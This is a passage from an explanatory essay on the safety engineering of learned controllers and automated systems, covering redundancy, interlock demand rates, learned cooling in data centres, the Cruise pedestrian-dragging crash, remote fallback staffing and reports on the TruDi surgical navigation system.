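*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that buying the second network from another company is weak evidence that its errors will be independent, because companies train on overlapping public data, build on the same base models and use the same tests to decide when a model is good enough. Separate training data should help more, provided that the datasets don't have the same gaps. For example, two companies that each collect their own images on sunny Californian roads will both have little data on snow.

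Different kinds of sensors are more promising because their physics limits which failures they share. A low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. But cameras and lidar both depend on light, so thick fog weakens both. Sensor coverage may also overlap less than the design drawings suggest. *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared camera and lidar detections in the same scenes and found that the objects both detected well were mostly very close to the car. A car at speed most needs confirmation of distant objects, but it may effectively have only one channel for detecting them.

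The channels also have to stay separate after the sensors. In the Tempe crash, radar, cameras and lidar all fed the same software for classifying objects, so having three kinds of sensor gave no protection against its faults. Two networks on one computer can both respond late when it overheats, and two networks trained on images labelled by the same people can both learn the same mistakes.

Engineers therefore have to measure independence, which makes it much less attractive. By the 3/n rule, 300 demands without a failure are enough to show that one channel fails less than once in 100 demands. If engineers could assume independence, 300 such demands for each channel would support a claim of one joint failure in 10,000. Without that assumption, they have to test the two channels together on about 30,000 demands without a joint failure. The demands also have to be varied, since 30,000 frames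 from one foggy morning are closer to a single test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that developers have to measure independence again whenever they update either model.

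## Rare demands and limits set for an older controller

A car encounters pedestrians all day, so its developers can test a detector on 30,000 of them. The interlock on a well-run storage tank, by contrast, may face one demand in ten years. Its designers rely on that rate when they choose the sensor, the valve and the testing schedule. A learned controller can change that rate even if nobody modifies the interlock.

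### How the demand rate enters the calculation

With one demand in ten years and a failure on 1 per cent of demands, the tank overflows about 0.001 times a year. The owner then installs a learned optimiser, a controller trained to get the most out of the plant, and it keeps the tank as full as it can. If demands rise to 20 a year, multiplying them by the chance of failure gives

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year,

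or an overflow every five years.

That figure may be much too high, depending on why the interlock fails. Often it fails because a part broke earlier and nobody noticed. A valve that has rusted open, for example, looks normal until it needs to close. Suppose staff test the interlock once a year and repair any faults. A fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for about six months. If the interlock is broken 1 per cent of the time, faults must arise about 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years.

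Each fault can cause only one overflow, because the overflow reveals the fault and staff repair it. The tank therefore cannot overflow more than about 0.02 times a year, however many demands there are. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, an engineering post from a chipmaker, gives a formula that covers both rare and frequent demands. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ, demands at a rate D, and tests are T years apart, the rate of harmful events is roughly

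λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2)).

The part in brackets approximates the chance that a demand arrives while the fault is still hidden. With λ at 0.02 and a yearly test, the results are:

| Demands a year | Overflows a year, by simple multiplication | Overflows a year, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 52 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

If hidden hardware faults were the only problem, a tank with a demand every week would thus overflow about once in fifty years, rather than once every two years, the result of the multiplication. Once in fifty years is still twenty times as often as its designers intended.

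The cap does not apply to systematic failures. Suppose the valve closes too slowly whenever two supply pumps run at once, which happens in 1 per cent of demands. Nothing is broken, the interlock passes its yearly test, and every new demand carries the same risk, so the figure of 0.2 a year still applies. The same is true of an interlock that measures the level with a camera and a network that misreads 1 per cent of pictures.

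The optimiser can also change the percentage. If running both pumps is efficient, they may be on during half of all demands instead of one in a hundred. Twenty demands a year would then produce ten overflows.

### Low-demand and high-demand operation

Functional-safety standards treat rare and frequent demands differently. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the three modes of operation in IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry. A safety function is in low-demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if it has to act more often. In continuous mode, it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation.

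The standard recommends grading low-demand functions by the probability of failure on each demand, and continuous functions by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For high-demand functions, it allows either measure. At safety integrity level 2, the hourly rate must be below one in a million, or a little less than one dangerous failure a century.

The boundary of one demand a year is a convention. The older definition in IEC's *mode of operation (SIL)* adds that a low-demand function must not face demands more than twice as often as staff test it. Hokstad, in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary. The table supports this, since the results of the two calculation methods diverge gradually and already differ by about a fifth at one demand a year.

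Crossing the boundary still changes the hardware requirement. At level 2, IEC 61511 allows a low-demand function to depend on a single set of hardware, but it requires a high-demand function to keep working after one hardware fault. An optimiser that raises demands from one in ten years to 20 a year could therefore leave the tank's interlock with too little hardware for level 2. Because nobody has modified the interlock, nothing may prompt anyone to check.

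More frequent testing is a poor way to compensate for more frequent demands. Lundteigen and colleagues analyze a drum that receives gas from equipment under too much pressure. An electronic system opens the drum's outlet when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical device opens it at a slightly higher pressure if the electronics fail. The target is less than one dangerous event in 10,000 years. To meet it, staff would have to test the electronic system 3.6 times a year if there were two demands a year, and 35.9 times, or about every ten days, if there were 20. Lundteigen and colleagues warn that very frequent tests are impractical and wear out the equipment.

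They recommend counting successful responses to real demands as tests. A valve that closed properly last week probably still works, so frequent demands have one advantage. The advantage is greatest when a second safeguard backs up the first, as at the drum, because a failed response then reveals the fault without causing an accident. If the tank has only one interlock, a failed response lets it overflow.

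### Why an optimiser runs near the limits

If a tank's trip is set at 9.85 m, a cautious operator stops filling well below that, because a trip interrupts the delivery and has to be explained. Whoever set the limit could therefore assume that the plant would seldom come near it. An optimiser stays well below the limit only if its designers build in that margin.

The most efficient setting is often close to a limit. Chilled water, for example, generally takes less energy to produce at higher temperatures. If energy use keeps falling up to the highest permitted temperature, the most efficient permitted setting is the limit itself.

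Small changes in margin can cause large changes in the demand rate. Suppose the tank's highest level each day varies around the operator's target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A target 17 cm below the trip point produces a demand about once in ten years. Raising the target to 8 cm below the trip point produces 20 a year. The owner gains 9 cm of fuel, less than 1 per cent of the tank, but demands rise about 200-fold. Real levels do not follow a bell curve exactly, especially at the extremes, but demands usually climb steeply as the margin shrinks.

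The optimiser may also hold the level more steadily, which reduces demands. If it cut the standard deviation to 1.25 cm, the level would almost never reach a trip point 8 cm above the target. But the owner could then raise the target to 2 cm below the trip point, which would bring demands back to 20 a year.

A learned model is also likely to predict worst near a limit that cautious operators avoided, because it has few examples from there. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues) reports a related problem at a large Google data centre. The team trained one model on a week of records from the existing controllers, and another on three hours of records made while they deliberately varied the fans and water valves within safe ranges. The first model had 56 times as much data but produced a worse controller, because the old controllers had kept conditions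 too steady to show how the fans and valves affected them.

In the same experiment, Lazic and colleagues say they aimed to run close to the upper limits on temperature and pressure without exceeding them, and they describe most existing controllers as somewhat conservative. Their controller cut costs by 6 per cent when it regulated the same temperature as the old ones, and by 9.3 per cent when it directly regulated the temperature of the air in front of the servers, which allowed slightly less cautious settings. Perhaps a third of the larger saving therefore came from the change of target. The runs lasted about a day each, and the researchers say that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

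There is little evidence about how learned controllers affect the rate of demands. The best-known studies of learned cooling report energy savings and sometimes violations of operating limits, but not how often an independent protective trip acted before and after the learned controller was installed. The rise to 20 demands a year in the tank example is an assumption, and an optimiser in another plant might cause fewer demands than the people it replaced.

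A plant could easily check whether the old figure still holds by counting demands. If they come once in ten years on average, the chance of two or more in a given month is about one in 29,000, so two trips in the optimiser's first month would be strong evidence that the figure no longer holds. The ordinary alarm below the trip point would show the change even sooner.

### Google's data centres

Google has the best-known learned controller in an industrial cooling plant. In 2016, its engineers and the AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings, and human operators applied them. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced a version that controlled the cooling directly.

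Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software calculated a confidence level that each possible action was good and dropped those with low confidence. It checked the best remaining actions against safety constraints that the operators had defined. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the system broke a constraint or an operator chose to leave AI control, the plant went back to conventional rules.

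At launch, the system used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the plant had before, and the improvement grew to around 30 per cent after nine months. These figures compare the system with past performance, so other changes in the data centres may have contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, because the system may instead have used predictions to choose settings. The local controller's check works the same way in either case.

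The two constraint lists are a good defence against a software bug in the cloud or a garbled message, and they help when a limit is missing from only one list. But if the same operators supplied both lists, they probably left the same limits out of both, and neither check will catch a setting that breaks one of those. The confidence check won't catch it either, because a network's high confidence that a setting will save energy can be justified even when the setting damages a pump in a way the network wasn't trained to predict.

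One of the system's successes shows how this might happen. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, admired how it used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Gamble and Gao report no harm from this. But if a plant's conventional rules had never produced water that cold, nobody would have needed a rule against it, even if the colder pipes would drip condensation onto electrical equipment.

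Google addressed the problem of running near limits by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, and accepted smaller savings in return. The software therefore kept the margin that a cautious operator would have kept. Gamble and Gao added that Google would widen the range as the technology matured. A good record inside the narrow range only weakly supports widening it, because that record contains little data on what happens outside the range.

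### Trials in two building complexes

A later project applied a similar method to commercial buildings and published far more detail. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller alternated with the rule-based one it was meant to improve on, usually daily, so that both ran in similar weather. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

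It chose 12 settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. From up to 100,000 combinations that met all the limits on the settings themselves, it removed any that seemed likely to break a limit on the results, such as the temperature of the water supply. Ten networks predicted each result over the next 15 minutes. If μ is their average prediction, σ the spread of the predictions and u the upper limit, a combination stayed in only if

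μ + σ ≤ u.

With a limit of 45°F, a combination with an average prediction of 44.6°F passed if the spread was 0.3°F but failed if it was 0.5°F. The software usually picked the passing combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted by a penalty for uncertainty. It tried a promising but less certain one 5 per cent of the time to learn from it.

This margin is modest. If the spread matched the true error and the errors followed a bell curve, a combination that barely passed would break the limit about one time in six. The researchers accepted occasional violations, which is reasonable when the limits protect shoppers' comfort but would not be for a pressure vessel.

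Choosing among so many candidates also makes rare errors matter more. If the networks wrongly pass one combination in 10,000, up to ten that break the limit survive each round. Breaking the limit often saves energy, and when it does, those ten will tend to be near the top of the list. An error rate measured on randomly chosen combinations therefore understates the risk from the one the software picks.

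The learned controller kept within most limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both controllers broke some of the same limits because people had set those limits too tightly. The learned controller's record is the best published evidence against the worry that optimisers constantly exceed their limits, although it concerns operating limits rather than demands on a separate interlock.

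Writing the limits down was difficult. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the results. The facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they could not list every constraint beforehand and had never had to state them so exactly. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted combination. At other times, the rule-based controller did something sensible, but they prevented its replacement from doing the same. The researchers worked with Trane, the building-management company, to relax those constraints.

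A limit that is too strict shows up in these ways, but a missing one does not, because the software finds a permitted setting that looks efficient. If engineers correct the list of limits mainly when it causes trouble, the list will therefore tend to become looser, and missing limits will stay missing until something breaks or an experienced person happens to notice. Comparing the two controllers' decisions would help here too, if engineers also looked for settings the old controller never used and asked why.

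For example, the 45°F limit on the water supply applied to a sensor in the common pipe, but each chiller (a machine that cools the water) had its own sensor. At times, the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that measured 43°F in the pipe. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, so the pipe sensor read exactly 45°F.

Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement because it corrected for a badly calibrated sensor, but that is true only if the pipe sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F low, the water was really at 47°F, above the limit. Under the older practice, a setting of 45°F would have kept the water within the limit whichever sensor was wrong. Nobody had written that margin down as a constraint, and the optimiser used it to save energy.

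If no permitted combination remained, or a violation exceeded the tolerable amount, the building returned to rule-based control. The old rules satisfy many unwritten constraints because they ran the building for years without causing damage. However, this protection begins only after a problem with one of the written constraints.

### Data centres in 2026

Learned cooling has since moved beyond trials. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), data centres increasingly use it and report double-digit savings, but the figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent in one working data centre, where the controller had learned from existing records. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026),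 concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

A deployment under way at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, shows how better control can affect a margin. The supplier, Phaidra, is led by Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement. When a large AI job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only once the coolant warms up, three to five minutes late, so operators overcool the building as a precaution. Phaidra's controller measures the electrical power going into the racks and responds in under ten seconds. Phaidra (2026) reports that in tests on working systems, this reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned conventional control. The two companies are now extending it across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled computers.

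Phaidra presents the steadier temperature as a reason to supply warmer water, which saves energy for more computing. Suppose the overshoot used to be 4°C and is now 1°C. The operator can make the water 3°C warmer and still have the same peak. But if the learned controller fails and the conventional one takes over during a surge, the 4°C overshoot returns on top of the warmer water, and the peak is 3°C higher than before. The chips slow down when they get too hot, so the likely result is lost computing time rather than a fire. In a chemical plant, the same trade could remove the margin that the backup controller needs.

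Another design's safety mechanism itself pushes the plant to its limits. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes software that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a network outputs 29°C and the limit is 27°C, the plant gets 27°C. Making the smallest possible correction gives good efficiency, but a network that keeps outputting values above the limit holds the plant at that limit for hours, and an error of one degree in the limit or the sensor matters the whole time.

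DCVerse also tests each controller in a digital twin, a computer model of the data centre, before it runs the real one. These tests can reveal that a controller breaks a known limit under unusual conditions, but not that it causes harm the twin does not model. If the twin calculates temperatures but not condensation or valve wear, a controller can pass every test and still cause both in the real data centre.

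### A robot arm for Hitachi

In a robot cell that people enter, demands are frequent from the start. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. The test case was a simulated robot arm that carries a workpiece to a target while a worker enters the same space in various ways. A network trained by trial and error plans the arm's movements, and its training does not guarantee that they are safe.

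The engineers started with a general list of ways AI components can fail, worked out which ones could affect this robot, and chose a countermeasure for each. They wrapped these countermeasures around the network in what they call an AI Safety Envelope. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* sorts the countermeasures into self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures.

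In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope also intervened when the network would have finished safely by itself, so the robot completed fewer tasks. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable. In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) describe the results as paving the way for such networks in safety-critical systems. That seems fair for a method, though all the evidence comes from simulation.

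A safety rate per scenario means little until multiplied by how often the scenario occurs. Suppose a robot with such an envelope collided with the worker in one scenario out of 10,000, and a real worker entered the cell 100 times a day, 250 days a year. That makes 25,000 entries and 2.5 collisions a year. Even zero collisions in 10,000 scenarios would be compatible, by the 3/n rule, with up to 7.5 a year. The cap from the tank does not help, because these failures come from the network and the envelope misjudging a situation, not from a hidden broken part. A factory would need far more testing or an additional safeguard that does not depend on the envelope, such as limiting the arm's speed and force so that a collision does little harm.

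The envelope also depends on its list of risks and on how the simulated worker moves. A simulator can supply the worker's exact position, whereas a real cell needs sensors, which can miss an arm behind a crate. Robot cells also have unwritten constraints, though they differ from those in a cooling plant. A conventional robot repeats one programmed path, so workers learn where they can safely stand or leave a tool. A network that plans a new path each time can avoid every collision in the simulation and still sweep through a place where people have put things down for years.

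## Stopping or handing over to a person as a safe fallback

When a guard on a mechanical press trips, it cuts the power and a brake stops the ram. The press is then safe whatever it was doing before, and it stays safe until somebody restarts it. The guard only has to detect that something is wrong, because the same response suits every case.

Other machines have no response that is always safe. A car that loses power at 30 m/s soon stops in a lane where the drivers behind it do not expect a stationary vehicle. A robot that holds a 20 kg casting with an electromagnet drops it when the current stops. An insulin pump should stop when its user's glucose is falling too fast, but a user whose pump stays off overnight can become dangerously ill from lack of insulin. Switching to a simpler trusted controller, as GlucOS does, helps only if that controller can handle the situation.

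A guard with several fallbacks has to identify the situation before it can choose between them. In a car, it often does this with the same learned perception whose mistake made a fallback necessary.

### The minimal risk condition

Developers of self-driving cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the industry document defining it excludes safety from its scope. A car parked across a fire station's exit could therefore meet the definition while blocking fire engines.

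Cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, could reach that condition in several ways. Their software monitored the car's equipment and ranked faults in five "degraded states", which are listed in an investigation report Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
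| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that could impair its driving | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car's fallback gets simpler as the car loses capabilities. This is sensible for faults inside the car, which its own diagnostics can often find. After a collision, however, the right response depends mainly on what is outside or under the car. Cruise used a separate collision detector to choose that response.

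### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

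Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used reports Cruise had commissioned from a law firm and an engineering firm, Exponent, to reconstruct what happened next. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of the point of impact |
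| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detector reports a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins, and traction control responds |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels puts the car in a degraded state |
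| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at speeds of up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking as she landed. Koopman adds that the car had tracked both her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider that they might hit each other. These are faults of perception and prediction like those at Tempe, but the dragging was caused by the fallback, which began after the car had stopped.

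### Why the car moved again

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision detector chose between pulling over and staying put based on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose the milder response of pulling over.

The detector located the impact from the positions of nearby objects just before it happened. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. In the report that Cruise released, Exponent concluded that the software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software's label for her made no difference, because the detector treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person. Cruise had avoided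 the labelling problem that contributed to the Tempe crash, but the car's choice of fallback still depended on locating her correctly.

The car also moved because of a mistake in its map. It had stopped in the outermost lane, where a car pulling over was supposed to end up, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. A correct map or a correct impact location would probably have kept the car still.

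Exponent found no broken sensor, computer or actuator and no software fault that could have contributed, so this was a systematic failure.

How sure should a car be before it moves after a collision? Let p be the probability that somebody is under it or caught on it, H the harm of moving in that case, and h the expected harm of staying in the lane, mostly from another vehicle running into it. If moving is otherwise harmless, the car should stay whenever

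p × H > h.

If H is 1,000 times h, the car should pull over only when the chance that somebody is there is below one in a thousand. A detector that locates 99 per cent of impacts correctly would not be good enough to justify moving on its output alone.

The car could also have waited for someone to look at the pictures, but it started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic. He suspects that public criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly.

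His rule works like the lift's door switch, and Cruise's car had no equivalent. Its left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

### How wheel slip ended the dragging

The car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet (6 m) because the left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024) quotes the investigators' explanation that the wheel was spinning on the woman's leg and a diagnostic program classified the mismatch as a failed wheel speed sensor.

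Stopping was the right response even though the diagnosis was wrong. The diagnostic compared four wheel speeds, so it did not matter that the software had lost track of the woman, misjudged the impact and used a faulty map. A check that measures something different can work even when everything upstream has failed, and here it may have spared her from being dragged another 80 feet.

A wheel-slip check can't be assumed to protect people under cars. If a person's clothing caught on the underbody and no wheel touched her, the wheel speeds might not change at all. Wheel slip is only a proxy for the hazard, and nobody had chosen it for this purpose. One lucky case is also little evidence of how often the check would work.

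The check was also slow. It acted four seconds after the car began to pull over, and the car took three more seconds to stop. The investigators call this an immediate stop in their report, but Koopman notes that the response defined for that state was to slow gradually, which is reasonable for a bad sensor in moving traffic. Braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped from 7.7 mph in half a second, so even here the wrong diagnosis delayed the stop.

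A hand-written rule given the same wrong position would have made the same choice, and the published report redacts much of how the collision detector worked. The contrast therefore does not show that simple programs are safe and learned ones dangerous. A better safeguard would have measured the hazard more directly, for example with a camera or contact strip under the car, and prevented the movement from starting.

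### The recall

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, largely because of how the company had disclosed the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide, and in November it recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise stated that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

The company estimated that its collision detector could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the true rate was one in 10 million, the chance of at least one such collision by then was 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. At one in 100 million, it was 5 per cent. A single event fits the higher rate better, but it is too little evidence to establish the true rate.

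Rates this low still matter across a fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise's chief executive had reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". That would be true for a single private car, but such crashes would be less rare across a whole fleet, and Cruise was planning to expand.

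Nobody found out how well the remedy worked in driverless service. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed its investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased business and had no software left on public roads.

### A fleet that stops at once

Staying put is the better choice for a car that has just hit somebody, but a stationary car can also be a hazard. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 and warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire.

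Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, the request goes to a human. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

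Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends a request every two hours, and a person needs 30 seconds to answer. Those 500 requests an hour would occupy about four people, so a staff of ten could handle them easily. Now suppose that, in a power cut, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. Ten staff can answer 20 requests a minute, which keeps only about 200 cars moving. At any given time, the other 800 would be waiting, each for about 40 minutes.

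The staff work as fast as before, but there were enough of them only while the cars needed help at different times. A power cut is a common cause that makes all the cars need help at once. An earthquake might also damage the phone network that carries the requests.

A fallback that is safe for one car may be unsafe for a fleet, because stopped cars can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

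Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at some dark junctions. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often staff had been correcting the cars, and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

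### How much time a person needs

In the Cruise crash, remote staff had too little time to act as a fallback. Fortune (2024) describes staff in Arizona watching the fleet around the clock. By the time a three-second video of the collision reached them, the car had already begun to pull over. One of them saw the woman on the hood and could hear the bumps, according to notes that a Cruise employee made while interviewing the staff for an internal review. The collision detector lacked this information, and the staff received it a few seconds too late.

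A person can serve as the last check only if

time before harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act.

According to Exponent's report, which Cruise filed, a typical driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected one. Stopping from the Cruise car's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even a driver who began reacting the moment the Nissan hit the woman would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but would have had only 2.9. A driver who began reacting when she landed in the lane would have needed at least 2.2 seconds, but would have had only 0.78.

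Those figures are for people who are already driving, with their eyes on the road and a foot near the brake. Someone supervising a car that drives itself may first have to look up, find the hazard and work out what the software is doing. At 30 m/s, the car travels 60 to 90 m during a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds, and farther if the supervisor needs extra time. ATG's car in Tempe alerted its inattentive operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to do anything useful.

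A handover needs another fallback to cover the time before the person takes control. If a car's software can keep the car safely in its lane for 20 seconds, the driver has time to take over before the car reaches roadworks. If the software cannot do that, the car has no competent driver until the person is ready.

People are a much better fallback when the process is slow. Operators have all afternoon to respond once a tank's inlet is closed. GlucOS hands dosing to the user after a mismatch lasting more than two hours, and a finger-prick test takes about a minute. Cruise's remote staff could probably have been an effective check too if the car had stayed still until they had watched the video. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps braked before the first impact. Preventing the dragging would have been easier, since the driver would only have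 had to keep a stopped car from moving.

### Staying ready for a rare demand

Having enough time does not help a person who has stopped paying attention. The better the automation works, the less a supervisor has to do and the less reason they have to expect trouble. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles and a supervisor covers 100 miles a shift, the supervisor will meet it once in 100,000 shifts on average. Nobody can stay alert for that particular fault, although a supervisor who regularly handles other problems may be ready for it.

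Frequent requests cause the opposite problem, because staff can learn to approve them without checking. Suppose remote staff answer 500 requests for confirmation in a shift and "yes" is correct for 499 of them. Someone who always answers "yes" is right 99.8 per cent of the time and works faster than a colleague who studies each picture. The Therac-25 operator who pressed the key to continue had likewise learned to do so from many harmless stops.

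Engineers test valves that seldom have to close, and employers can test people the same way. At airports, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners regularly have weapons to find and employers can measure how often they miss them. A robotaxi company could likewise mix recorded emergencies into the requests its staff receive. This would measure how often the human check fails, but only for the kinds of emergency that someone thought to include.

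### Sinus surgery with TruDi

A person can catch a machine's error only with information that does not come from the machine. A surgeon operating inside a patient's head with a navigation system may have little such information, and so may miss the system's errors despite being attentive, highly trained and able to stop at any moment.

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are during an operation. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the system's first three or so years on the market, before machine learning was added. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions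 and adverse events.

The later reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after injuries to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify that claim.

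Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but calculating the change in risk requires knowing how many operations used the system. Suppose surgeons used it 1,000 times a year before the change. Eight reports in 3,000 operations would be one per 375. If use then grew to 9,375 operations a year, 100 reports in four years would also be one per 375, and the risk would not have changed. If use only doubled, the rate would be one per 80, almost five times as high.

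The reports are also uncertain. The FDA cautions that they often lack detail, that several may concern one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. Publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to report events they would previously have ignored. In another case from the same investigation, at least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, although as the manufacturer it has an interest in that conclusion.

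Even a proven rise in the injury rate would not show which part of the system was responsible. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a short, valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments, which may come from a different part of the system. Surgeons may also have started using TruDi for harder operations.

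Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury, and Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. The companies are right that the public evidence does not demonstrate a causal link, but it does not show that the system is safe either, and a rise of this size deserves a proper investigation. Records of each operation, with the software version and the displayed and true positions of the instruments, would help considerably in determining whether the system contributed to the injuries.

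The case still helps in judging the surgeon as a safeguard. In a court filing, one patient's lawyer said the surgeon's records showed that he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. If so, his skill and attention could not have helped, because nothing he relied on had warned him. A surgeon can check the display independently by touching a landmark visible through the endoscope and confirming that the display shows the same position. That check works well near the landmark and less well deeper in, where the surgeon most needs the display.

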